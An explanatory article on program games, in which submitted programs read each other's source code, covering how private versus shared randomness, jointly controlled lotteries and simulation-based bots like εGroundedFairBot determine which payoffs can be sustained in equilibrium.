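# Randomized programs and shared randomness in games between programs that read each other's source code

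## Games played by submitted programs, and where chance enters

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the source code of the other players' programs as input and returns an action. The actions are played simultaneously, and each player receives the payoff for the resulting combination. The available actions and their payoffs are those of an ordinary game, called the base game. A player who chooses and submits a program is called its principal, which distinguishes the person or firm from the program.

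Researchers arrived at this set-up several times. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces its central trick to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee and a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard, with a later version in a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with the concept and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it further. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz had software agents on the internet in mind, and his example is two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds the examples of smart contracts, AI agents whose source code other agents can inspect, and transparent institutions.

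Programs may also use random numbers, which each program can draw privately or all of them can read from a shared source. The outcomes that self-interested principals can sustain depend on which kind of randomness the programs have. The reasons are easier to see after looking at deterministic programs.

### The exact-copy program

The usual test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

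| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two players who follow their own interest therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

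Letting programs choose makes no difference if they cannot see each other, because submitting a program that defects is then equivalent to defecting directly. Access to the source code can change the outcome. Suppose both principals submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each principal gets 3. If one principal switches to a different program, the texts no longer match and the other principal's program defects. The principal who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both of which are worse than 3.

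A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no principal gains by replacing only their own. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. Tennenholtz's proof works in every prisoner's dilemma, not just the one with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, because it relies only on mutual cooperation giving both players a higher payoff than mutual defection. He took the underlying idea from John von Neumann's 1945 draft on computer design, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare.

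To check whether the other program is "identical to mine", a program needs its own source code. Most authors assume that each program has access to it. Oesterheld points out that this assumption is unnecessary, because one can write the program as a quine, which can reproduce its own source code.

Readable code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not guarantee it. Two programs that defect whatever they read are also in equilibrium. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that for any equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise, programs that always play those same actions are also in equilibrium.

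### Two versions of the same idea, and a loop without end

The exact-copy program works only if both principals submit the same text, down to the last character. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Filan examples of how this can fail. One principal might leave an extra space somewhere. Or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs then defect against each other, even though both are sensible ways to write the same plan. Principals who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is mostly impossible for those who write complicated programs independently, perhaps years apart.

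Filan notes in the interview that these two programs are not just one program written in two ways, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. Looser checks of the text can be exploited. In an early tournament of such programs, as Oesterheld remembers it, many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and the winner contained those words and defected anyway. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

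The obvious repair is to run the other program and copy what it does, ignoring its text. Such a copier cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. This would work well if one principal had to submit a copier first and the other could respond to it, because the second principal would get 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and only 1 by submitting one that defects.

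Suppose both principals submit copiers, P and Q. To determine Q's action, P runs Q with P as its input. That run of Q has to determine P's action, so it runs P with Q as its input, which repeats the original computation. A deterministic program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so the second run of P leads to a third, and no run ever returns an answer.

If a run never stops, the principals' payoffs depend on convention. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a small programming language with no loops and no command for running another program. Oesterheld allows a run that never stops to count as some default action, such as defection, in which case two copiers would get 1 each. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined and look for programs that do stop.

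There are two known ways around the loop. The first is to use programs that reason about each other in a formal logic of provability. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that such programs can cooperate without having identical source code. Duclaux and colleagues also take this approach, and cite the danger of infinite recursion as their reason for not using simulation. Cooper and colleagues object that proving anything about a large, opaque program, such as a neural network, may be hard or impossible, whereas running it is easy. The second way is to keep simulation but add randomness. If a program that copies its opponent's simulated move occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, the chain of simulations will eventually end.

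### Mixed strategies, threats and feasible payoffs

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. When programs randomize, a player's expected payoff is their average payoff across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, the first player's expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and the second's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

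Would the second player put up with 1.8? That depends on how badly the first can hurt them if they refuse. The minimax payoff measures this. It is the lowest expected payoff to which the other players, mixing independently, can hold a player who makes the best of it:

minimax payoff of player i = min over the others' mixed strategies of [ max over i's actions of i's expected payoff ]

The other players fix their probabilities first, and player i then picks the best reply, knowing those probabilities but not which actions will be drawn from them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's harshest choice is to defect, and the best reply is to defect too, so the minimax payoff is 1. A set of payoffs is individually rational if everyone gets at least their minimax payoff, and strictly so if everyone gets more. The split of 3.8 and 1.8 meets the strict condition, but a split in which one player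 always cooperates and gets 0 isn't individually rational, because that player could always do better by defecting.

Threats determine which payoffs players will accept, but the players must also be able to reach those payoffs. Cooper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feasibility. Payoffs are feasible without correlation if the players can reach them on average when each follows a mixed strategy and their draws are independent (a draw is the value that a coin flip or random number takes). Payoffs are feasible with correlation if some joint distribution over combinations of actions yields them on average, so a shared random event can coordinate the players' actions.

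In some games the distinction makes no difference to anybody. It makes a large one in a coordination game, where two players want to pick the same action but disagree about which:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the players want a fair outcome, with equal expected payoffs. Let player 1 play A with probability p and player 2 play A with probability q, independently. They meet on A with probability pq and on B with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so player 1 expects 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and player 2 expects pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). These are equal only if pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q = 1. Each player then expects 3pq = 3p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.75 at p = 1/2.

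If both players can see the same fair coin, they can both play A on heads and B on tails. They then always match, half the time on A and half the time on B, and each expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. This is twice what they expect with two separate fair coins, because those disagree half the time and both players then get nothing. The players' expected payoffs add up to 3 times the probability that they match. Players who mix independently can match for certain only if both always play A or both always play B, which gives (2, 1) or (1, 2). Any payoffs between those two that still add up to 3 require correlation.

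Player 1's minimax payoff in this game is 2/3. If player 2 plays A with probability q, player 1 expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B, and chooses whichever is greater. Player 2 minimizes that payoff by setting q = 1/3, which makes both equal to 2/3. By symmetry, player 2's minimax payoff is also 2/3.

A payoff of 0.75 each is therefore strictly individually rational, though by a small margin. The play that produces it is not an equilibrium of the base game, because player 1 can get 1 by always playing A against an opponent who flips a fair coin. Programs can prevent this deviation by checking each other's text and responding to any change with the mix that holds the deviator to 2/3. Neither principal then gains by switching programs. Tennenholtz's 2004 theorem extends the argument to all payoffs that are individually rational and feasible without correlation.

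The players need no such threat to follow the shared coin here. When it lands heads and player 2 plays A, player 1 gets 2 by also playing A and 0 otherwise. Player 2 likewise gets 1 by playing A when player 1 does, and 0 otherwise. Reading code lets principals punish each other for switching programs, while sharing a coin enlarges the set of payoffs available to enforce. As long as the programs' draws are independent, the two players cannot both get the same expected payoff above 0.75, even if their programs read each other's code.

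### Three places for a coin

Whether the draws are independent depends on where in the process they happen.

A principal can choose at random which program to submit. Duclaux and colleagues allow chance only at this stage, since their programs always return one definite action. They define a mixed program equilibrium as an equilibrium in which the principals choose their programs at random. If the set of available programs is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one such equilibrium exists. Tennenholtz left mixtures of programs for further study.

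A coin of this kind has already been flipped by the time the programs run, and every other program can read the result in the source code. In the coordination game, player 1 could flip a coin to choose between submitting "always play A" and "always play B", and player 2 could submit a program that reads which one it is and matches it. Each would get 1.5 on average. But player 1 would rather submit "always play A" every time, for a payoff of 2. To fix this, Cooper and colleagues suggest that every principal write a random number into their program and that the programs combine the numbers, so that no single principal controls the result.

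The program can also flip a coin itself after submission, as Tennenholtz's programs do. Each one outputs a probability for every action, and the computer then draws an action. The other programs can read these probabilities in the code, but they read it before the computer makes the draw. This randomness is private, meaning that each program's random numbers are independent of the others'. Two programs with private randomness again get 0.75 each in the coordination game, no matter how thoroughly they analyze each other's code.

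Finally, all programs can receive the same sequence of random numbers, which somebody has to supply. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a central party that generates the numbers and gives them to every player. Players may have private numbers as well. With shared randomness, the programs can do what the two players did with their common coin and get 1.5 each.

### The random sequence as an input

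In everyday programming, a program gets a random number by calling a function. In the theory of simulating programs, Cooper and colleagues instead treat every program as deterministic and give it the randomness as an additional input, an infinite sequence of independent numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A program that should cooperate with probability 0.6 does so if the first number is below 0.6. Chance enters only through this sequence, so a program that reads the same code and receives the same sequence always does the same thing.

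Oesterheld uses a version in which programs take an endless string of random bits as input. For example, a program can cooperate a quarter of the time by cooperating when its first two bits are both 0. He chose this version so that he could prove things about coin-flipping programs in ordinary arithmetic by going through the cases for the first few bits.

Cooper and colleagues then define two kinds of program game, which differ only in what the programs receive. In the uncorrelated game, each program receives the other programs' code and a private sequence. The correlated game adds one sequence that all the programs share. In both games, a principal's payoff is the expected payoff over all possible sequences.

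Treating the random sequence as an input matters only because the programs can run each other. A program that simulates another must supply all of the other program's inputs, including the random sequence, so it chooses the other program's coin flips. It can pass on its own sequence unchanged or drop the first few numbers and pass on the rest. It can also split the sequence into its odd-numbered and even-numbered entries and run the other program once on each, which yields two independent samples of that program's behavior.

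When randomness is private, the simulator does not have the random numbers that the other program will receive in the real game, so it has to supply its own. As Oesterheld told Filan, "I have to give them my randomness". The simulated move is then a fair sample of the other program's behaviour, but it does not predict that program's actual move. With a shared sequence, the simulator has the right numbers, and the simulated move matches the real one if the opponent uses no other randomness.

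The coordination game shows how much one run of another program's code reveals about that program's move when random sequences are private and when they are shared. Suppose program 1 plays A if the first number in its sequence is below 1/2 and B otherwise, while program 2 runs program 1's code on program 2's own sequence and plays the result. If the sequences are private, the two programs' moves match half the time, and each player's expected payoff is 0.75. If the sequence is shared, the run produces the move program 1 actually plays, so the moves always match and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. The pair is not a program equilibrium in either case, because the first principal would gain by submitting "always play A", which program 2 would copy.

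Controlling the random sequence may also let a simulator end the loop between P and Q. The loop never ended because each program kept receiving the same input. When the input includes a random sequence, the simulator can pass on a different one, such as its own sequence with the first number removed. A deterministic program that ran another simulation on the longer sequence may return an action immediately on the shorter one.

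## Mixed payoffs and joint lotteries in the first theorems

Tennenholtz (2004) proved that the payoffs principals can get in program equilibrium are exactly those that are individually rational and feasible without correlation. His programs may flip coins, but each program flips its own. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removed that limit by having the principals combine their separate coin flips into a shared one. Both results depend on who can see the result of a coin flip before choosing an action.

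### Programs that output probabilities

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof use only a few commands. They can store a mixed strategy in a variable, test whether two things are equal, choose the next step based on the result, and finish with DO followed by a mixed strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, DO(1, 0) means "cooperate with certainty" and DO(0.6, 0.4) means "cooperate with probability 0.6". A program stops when it reaches DO, and the computer then draws an action from the mixed strategy.

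Every path through a program must end in a DO, whatever the other programs are. A principal who submits a text that breaks this rule gets a very bad payoff, so nobody has a reason to submit one. A machine with k binary digits can represent a probability only to within 2^−k, but Tennenholtz sets this rounding aside as a detail to which the results can be adapted.

The language is just as restrictive about what a program can learn from the others, and this matters for the proof. A program can check whether another player's text equals its own, or whether two other players' texts are equal. It cannot search a text for a particular word or work out what a text would do.

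### One text for every player

Any combination of mixed strategies whose expected payoffs are individually rational can be made an equilibrium. All the principals submit the same text, which contains a table of mixed strategies with one row and one column for each player. The entry in row i and column i is what player i should play if everyone keeps to the agreement. The entry in row i and any other column j is what player j should play to punish player i. Together, the punishing entries in row i hold player i to the minimax payoff.

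Each program knows its own player's number and runs as follows:

1. It goes through the other players in order, comparing each player's text with its own.
2. If player i's text differs, it outputs its own entry in row i and stops.
3. If all the texts agree, it outputs its own entry in its own row.

In the coordination game, suppose both players agree to choose A with probability 1/2, for an expected payoff of 0.75 each. The table then has four entries. Two are the agreed fair coin flips, one for each player. In the third, player 2 punishes player 1 by choosing A with probability 1/3, and in the fourth, player 1 punishes player 2 by choosing A with probability 2/3. Either punishment holds the punished player's expected payoff to 2/3.

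This is an equilibrium because no principal can gain by switching programs alone. If principal i switches, every other program finds a difference only at player i, because the remaining texts still agree. Those programs play their parts of the punishment, so principal i expects at most the minimax payoff, whatever the new program does. Principal i already received at least that much under the agreement. The programs may punish the wrong player if two principals switch at once, but this doesn't affect the result, because equilibrium only concerns switches by one principal at a time.

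Tennenholtz proves only this direction. He also asserts the converse, that every program equilibrium has payoffs of this kind, and the converse follows from how his language works.

Feasibility is easy to show. Once the principals have submitted their texts, each program outputs one mixed strategy, and the computer draws from each one independently. Players can therefore reach the same expected payoffs by mixing independently.

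To see why equilibrium payoffs are individually rational, suppose principal i knows the programs the others have submitted. Those programs can only test texts for equality, so they respond the same way to every text that differs from all of theirs. Principal i can work out the mixed strategies they would output in response to such a text and submit a program that plays the best reply, adding a superfluous line if necessary so that its text matches nobody else's. That program earns the best possible payoff against those independent mixed strategies, which by definition is at least the minimax payoff. If principal i were getting less than the minimax payoff, the original programs would therefore not have been in equilibrium.

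With two players, a principal can guarantee at least the minimax payoff whatever the programming language, provided that the other program cannot see the draw. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees this payoff against anything the other player does, and the principal can submit a program that outputs that strategy.

### Why private coins give a deviator no cover

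Randomizing normally makes cheating hard to detect. Suppose player 1 has promised to choose A half the time in the coordination game, and player 2 can observe only actions. If player 1 chooses A, player 2 can't tell whether player 1 kept the promise, because an honest player would also choose A half the time. It takes many rounds to distinguish a 60% chance of A from the promised 50%.

In Tennenholtz's construction, the programs compare the probabilities written in their text. If player 2 kept flipping a fair coin, player 1 could raise their expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.8 by choosing A with probability 0.6. But player 1 would have to change the number in the text, which triggers the punishment. Even a change from 0.5 to 0.5001 triggers it with certainty, before the computer draws any action. Player 1 also can't leave the text alone and rig the coin, because the computer makes the draw.

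Mixed strategies are therefore as easy to enforce here as definite actions, because the programs compare texts. A program that runs its opponent instead gets only a sampled action, as player 2 did when observing player 1 directly.

### Payoffs that independent draws cannot reach

Perfect enforcement doesn't help with payoffs that the programs have no way to produce, such as 1.5 each in the coordination game. The players there would follow a common coin willingly. Kalai and colleagues use a game in which they would not:

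| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, and it guarantees at least 2, which is also the minimax payoff. If the players could take turns winning the 10, they would average 5 each. They play only once, however, so they would have to flip a coin to decide who wins it.

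Suppose that player 1 fights with probability p and player 2 with probability q, independently. Player 1 expects 2pq + 10p(1 − q) and player 2 expects 2pq + 10q(1 − p). These are equal only if p = q, in which case each player expects 10p − 8p². This is highest at p = 5/8, where each expects 3 1/8. Each would get 5 by taking turns, but independent draws sometimes lead both players to fight and sometimes lead both to relinquish. The 2007 working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, uses a version in which a mutual fight yields only 1 each. The best equal payoff from independent draws is then 2 7/9, while taking turns still yields 5.

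To get 5 each, the players need a common coin to choose the winner and a threat, which conditional programs already supply, to keep the loser from fighting. Without the threat, if the coin selects player 1 to relinquish while player 2 fights, player 1 gets 0 by relinquishing and 2 by fighting anyway. The standard way to add common randomness to a game is Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a device sends the players signals before they choose and each player finds it best to follow the signal. The only correlated equilibrium here is for both to fight.

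### A common coin made from two private ones

The players can flip the coin themselves, without a third party, by using a jointly controlled lottery. Each player contributes a random number, and the combination of the numbers decides the outcome. Kalai and colleagues take the idea from Manuel Blum's work on flipping coins by telephone and from Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games.

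One bit per player is enough for the coordination game. Each principal picks 0 or 1 at random and includes it with their program. The programs add the two bits modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 gives 0. Both play A if the sum is 0 and B if it is 1.

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 0** | sum 0, both play A: 2, 1 | sum 1, both play B: 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 picks 1** | sum 1, both play B: 1, 2 | sum 0, both play A: 2, 1 |

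Player 1 wants the sum to be 0. If player 2 picks each bit with probability 1/2, the sum is 0 with probability 1/2 whichever bit player 1 picks, and also if player 1 randomizes between them. The same is true for player 2, so each has an expected payoff of 1.5 and neither can gain by choosing the bit differently.

Each player protects themselves by flipping a fair coin. If player 2 picked 0 with probability 0.6, player 1 could always pick 0 and expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, leaving player 2 with 1.4. *Jointly controlled lotteries with biased coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2020) studies the harder problem in which the players must use coins that somebody else gives them.

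The players must also choose their bits without seeing each other's. Kalai and colleagues describe two people who want to allocate one indivisible item fairly. Whoever gets the item has a payoff of 3, and the other person has a payoff of 2. Each signs a contract and puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first person gets the item, and otherwise the second does, so each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Cryptography can replace the envelope. One person commits to a bit by writing down the product of either two or three large primes, and nobody else can practically work out the bit until that person reveals the factors.

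In a program game, simultaneous submission serves the same purpose as the envelope, because the principals can no longer change their bits by the time the programs can read each other's. The seeds that Cooper and colleagues suggest writing into programs are longer versions of these bits.

Tennenholtz's language is too weak for this lottery, at least in its simplest form. Suppose the principals use two texts that differ only in a superfluous line, and both contain the instruction "play A if the other text equals mine, otherwise play B". If each principal picks one of the texts at random, both programs play A half the time and both play B half the time, as intended. But player 2 can do better by submitting a different program that always plays B. Player 1's program then plays B because the texts differ, so player 2 gets 2 every time. A test for equality cannot distinguish a text that differs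 only in the superfluous line from one that breaks the agreement. To run the lottery safely, a program has to compare the agreed part of the text separately from the random part.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues build this separation into their model. They replace programs with commitment devices, which also include lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements. Each player chooses a device, which then picks the player's action based on the opponent's device. The model represents this with a rule that assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices, and it contains no source code or computation.

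A device responds to the other device, never to the action that the other device chooses. This avoids circular commitments. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Both final prices are well defined if each shop instead posts a price along with a rule for responding to the other's posted price. Players can also choose an action in the base game without committing, and the other player's device can't see that action.

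In the proof, a committing player's device has three parts:

- a plan x, which lists a probability for every combination of actions in the base game
- a number r between 0 and 1
- a fallback action s

If the two plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each combination of actions, with lengths equal to the probabilities in the plan. The segment that contains the fractional part determines what both players do. If the plans differ, or if either player declines to commit, each player plays their fallback action.

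In the game of fighting and relinquishing, the plan could give probability 1/2 to "player 1 fights, player 2 relinquishes" and 1/2 to the reverse. The players use the first combination if the fractional part of their sum is below 0.5, and the second otherwise. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If player 1 had submitted 0.95 instead, the fractional part would have been 0.55, so player 2 would have fought and player 1 would have relinquished.

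In equilibrium, each player submits the agreed plan, draws r uniformly, and draws a fallback action s from the mixed strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax payoff. Player 1 can deviate in two ways. Choosing r differently leaves the odds unchanged, because adding a fixed number to player 2's uniform draw and keeping the fractional part yields another uniform draw. If player 1 instead submits a different plan or none at all, player 2 plays the fallback action. Player 1 knows nothing about that draw and so expects at most the minimax payoff.

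This proves the theorem for every finite two-player game. A single set of devices can produce, in equilibrium, any payoffs that are individually rational and feasible with correlation. That set is infinite, but a finite version is enough for many purposes. If the players choose r from n equally spaced values, the construction works for every plan whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. The one-bit lottery is the case n = 2. For games whose payoffs are rational numbers, Kalai and colleagues sketch a proof that a finite set of devices can produce all of these equilibrium payoffs exactly only if the payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

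The theorem doesn't explain how the players would settle on a plan. They have to submit exactly the same x out of infinitely many, which is another form of the exact-copy program's weakness. The paper compares this to a real estate office with a huge number of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Its authors find it hard to imagine the two doing so without talking first, but fairly likely if they can talk.

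With more than two players, a joint lottery can also make punishments harsher. Suppose player 3 names A or B and loses 1 if players 1 and 2 both choose the other letter. If players 1 and 2 mix independently, their best option is to each flip a fair coin. A quarter of the time, they then both choose the letter player 3 didn't name, so player 3's expected payoff is −0.25. If they share a coin that player 3 can't see, they can always choose the same letter, which lowers player 3's expected payoff to −0.5. An agreement that gives player 3 an expected payoff of −0.4 fails under Tennenholtz's independent punishments but can hold if the punishers coordinate. Kalai and colleagues state that their technique extends to any number of players in this way.

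### When the other side can see the punishing draw

A commitment device outputs a definite action, so a player who wants to choose the fallback action at random, as a punishment, has to make the draw before submitting the device. If the opponent's device can see the result, the punishment may be less effective. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this difficulty by leaving the draw to the computer.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this by giving each player two styles of fighting. Player 1 is a trendsetter who wants the styles to differ, and player 2 is a copier who wants them to match:

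| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trendsetter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trendsetter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trendsetter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

To punish the copier, the trendsetter picks a style at random. The copier then matches it half the time and gets 2 on average. If the copier's device can read the trendsetter's draw, it can match every time, and the copier gets 3. Suppose the players had agreed on a plan worth 7 to the trendsetter and 2.5 to the copier. The copier would keep to the plan if the draw were hidden but abandon it if the draw were visible.

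In the 2010 proof, no device can respond to the opponent's fallback action, a restriction chosen for simplicity. The paper also mentions an alternative in which a device punishes any opposing device that conditions on the punishing action.

A programmer has less freedom to rule out such devices, because source code exposes everything written in it. But programs can combine the two methods. The principals write their lottery numbers into the text, and the programs compare everything except those numbers. If the rest matches, they add the numbers and play the plan. Otherwise, they output the punishing mixed strategy, and the computer draws the action. Changing only the number doesn't alter the odds, and a principal who changes anything else faces a draw that no program could read beforehand. Programs can therefore achieve correlated payoffs down to the ordinary minimax payoff in any language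 that lets them compare parts of a text and output probabilities.

### Matching pennies and the order of moves

The difference between a hidden and a visible draw is greatest in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets +1 if the sides match and −1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the opposite. Suppose player 2 wants to punish player 1.

If player 2 can see player 1's draw before choosing, player 2 shows the other side every time, so player 1 gets −1 even when randomizing. If neither can see the other's draw, player 2 flips a fair coin, and player 1 expects 0 from either side. If player 1 can see player 2's draw, player 1 copies it and gets +1, the best payoff in the game, despite player 2's attempt at punishment.

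| Who sees what | Player 1's payoff | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 sees player 1's draw | −1 | max over player 1's actions of [ min over player 2's actions ] |
| Neither sees the other's draw | 0 | min over player 2's mixed strategies of [ max over player 1's actions ] |
| Player 1 sees player 2's draw | +1 | min over player 2's actions of [ max over player 1's actions ] |

The minimax payoff in both folk theorems is the 0 in the middle row. Tennenholtz gets it by having the computer make the random draw late, and Kalai and colleagues get it by excluding devices that could read the draw. The bottom row covers a principal who flips a coin and writes the punishing action into readable code.

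Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study a model that corresponds to the top row. A strategy in their model is a rule that picks a player's action based on the other player's actual action. They prove that in a two-player game, a combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if each player gets at least the payoff calculated as in the top row. In matching pennies this payoff is −1 for both players, so even an outcome in which player 1 always wins can be an equilibrium outcome. For example, player 1 adopts the rule "show whatever the other player shows", and player 2 always shows heads. Player 2 loses, but switching to tails would only lead player 1 to show tails too.

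Player 2 might instead adopt the rule "show the opposite of whatever the other player shows". No pair of actions satisfies both rules. Bastianello and Ismail give both players the worst payoff in the game when this happens, so player 2 still gains nothing. Programs that each wait for the other's action run into the same circularity, because only one of them can choose its action after seeing the other's.

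This is relevant to a more general folk theorem from 2009, in which principals may submit programs of any kind, without the limits of Tennenholtz's loop-free language, and payoffs are discounted for the computing time used. Correlated payoffs are then available in equilibrium down to each player's "pure minimax". "Pure" means that the punishment is a definite action, but the minimax value also depends on the order of moves.

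If the punisher must commit to an action first, the pure minimax in matching pennies is +1 for each player. The two players' payoffs add up to 0, so no outcome gives both of them +1, and the theorem provides no equilibrium for this game. If the punisher replies to the other player's action, the pure minimax is −1 and every outcome qualifies. +1 seems the more natural reading of the name, since the minimizing player moves first in the usual notation. But a theorem that covers all the payoffs in the commitment folk theorem, and more, would have to use −1. The theorem may instead be more general only in the programs it allows, in which case +1 remains possible.

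## How a small chance of stopping lets two programs simulate each other

Two copiers that run each other never return an action, and they would still have a problem if each could learn the other's behavior without running anything. Jessica Taylor considered this case in a comment on a research forum, where she proposed a program called NicerBot for players with a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether a program's probability of returning a given action is above or below a chosen threshold, even if that program also uses the oracle. Its answers must agree with what the programs then do, and it may randomize an answer when the probability equals the threshold.

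NicerBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it finds out from the oracle how likely its opponent is to cooperate, and cooperates with that same probability. If p is the probability that one NicerBot cooperates with another, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)p

Subtracting (1 − ε)p from both sides gives εp = ε, so p = 1. Any lower answer from the oracle would be wrong, because NicerBot would then cooperate with a higher probability than the oracle gave. With ε = 0.01, for example, an answer of p = 0.5 would lead NicerBot to cooperate with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

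If ε is 0, NicerBot only copies its opponent, and the equation becomes p = p, which every probability satisfies. The oracle could consistently answer that both programs always cooperate, that both always defect, or anything in between. The outcome is therefore undetermined, even though the oracle answers at once, without a loop. If ε is above 0, NicerBot has a small chance of cooperating outright, and the only solution is that both programs always cooperate.

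An ordinary computer cannot provide a reflective oracle, but NicerBot doesn't need its opponent's exact probability of cooperating. It can run the opponent once and copy the result, because a single run cooperates with exactly that probability. A forum comment described this version in 2013, and Oesterheld later named it εGroundedFairBot and analyzed it in *Robust program equilibrium* (online 2018, print 2019).

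### How εGroundedFairBot works

The program has two instructions:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent's program):
    with probability ε, return "cooperate"
    otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program
        as its input, and return the action it returns
```

Suppose both principals submit this program with ε = 0.2. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.2. Program 1's run might go as follows:

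1. Program 1 draws 0.71, so it runs program 2's code.
2. The simulated program 2 draws 0.43, so it runs program 1's code.
3. The simulated program 1 draws 0.08 and returns "cooperate" without running anything.
4. The simulated program 2 copies this and returns "cooperate", and program 1 then cooperates in the real game.

Program 2 runs its own chain of simulations, with its own random numbers and probably a different length. Every chain ends in a run that cooperates without simulating the other program, and all the runs above it copy that action, so both programs cooperate. Their source code doesn't have to match, because neither program compares the two texts.

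At each step, the chain grows by another simulation with probability 1 − ε, so it contains at least k simulations with probability (1 − ε)^k. This approaches 0 as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1 (almost surely), although no fixed number of steps is always enough. Summing these probabilities over k ≥ 1 gives the average number of simulations per program, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 4 when ε = 0.2.

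The two principals can choose different values of ε, and one of them can choose 0. A plain copier's simulation of εGroundedFairBot also returns an answer, because every second run in the chain has a chance of stopping.

### When no principal gains by switching

Suppose principal 2 submits εGroundedFairBot, and principal 1 considers a program that defects against it with probability q. Principal 2's program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs principal 1's program and copies the result. It therefore defects with probability d = (1 − ε)q.

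With private randomness, the simulated action and the real one are independent draws. Principal 1's program also can't cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both cases apart from the random numbers. The four possible outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are:

| Outcome | Probability | Principal 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
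| Both cooperate | (1 − q)(1 − d) | 3 |
| Only program 1 defects | q(1 − d) | 5 |
| Only program 2 defects | (1 − q)d | 0 |
| Both defect | qd | 1 |

Principal 1's expected payoff is 3 + 2q − 3d − qd. Replacing d with (1 − ε)q gives

3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q²

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the last two terms can be positive. Principal 1 then gets at most 3, the payoff from never defecting, so two copies of εGroundedFairBot are in equilibrium. If ε is above 1/3, a small enough q makes the payoff greater than 3. With ε = 0.4, the best deviation is to defect with probability 1/6, which gives an expected payoff of about 3.017.

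A principal who considered only constant defection would set the limit on ε too high. A program that always defects has an expected payoff of 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 when ε is at most 1/2. At ε = 0.4 its expected payoff is only 2.6, but a program that defects occasionally still gains by doing so.

Occasional defection is harder to deter because a player who mostly cooperates loses less when the other program defects. Either kind of defector gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator (5 instead of 3). When the other program defects, a player who is cooperating at the time loses 3 (0 instead of 3), while a player who always defects loses 4 (1 instead of 5). Since the other program copies a defection with probability 1 − ε, deterrence requires 3(1 − ε) to be at least 2 for the occasional defector, but only 4(1 − ε) to be at least 2 for the constant one.

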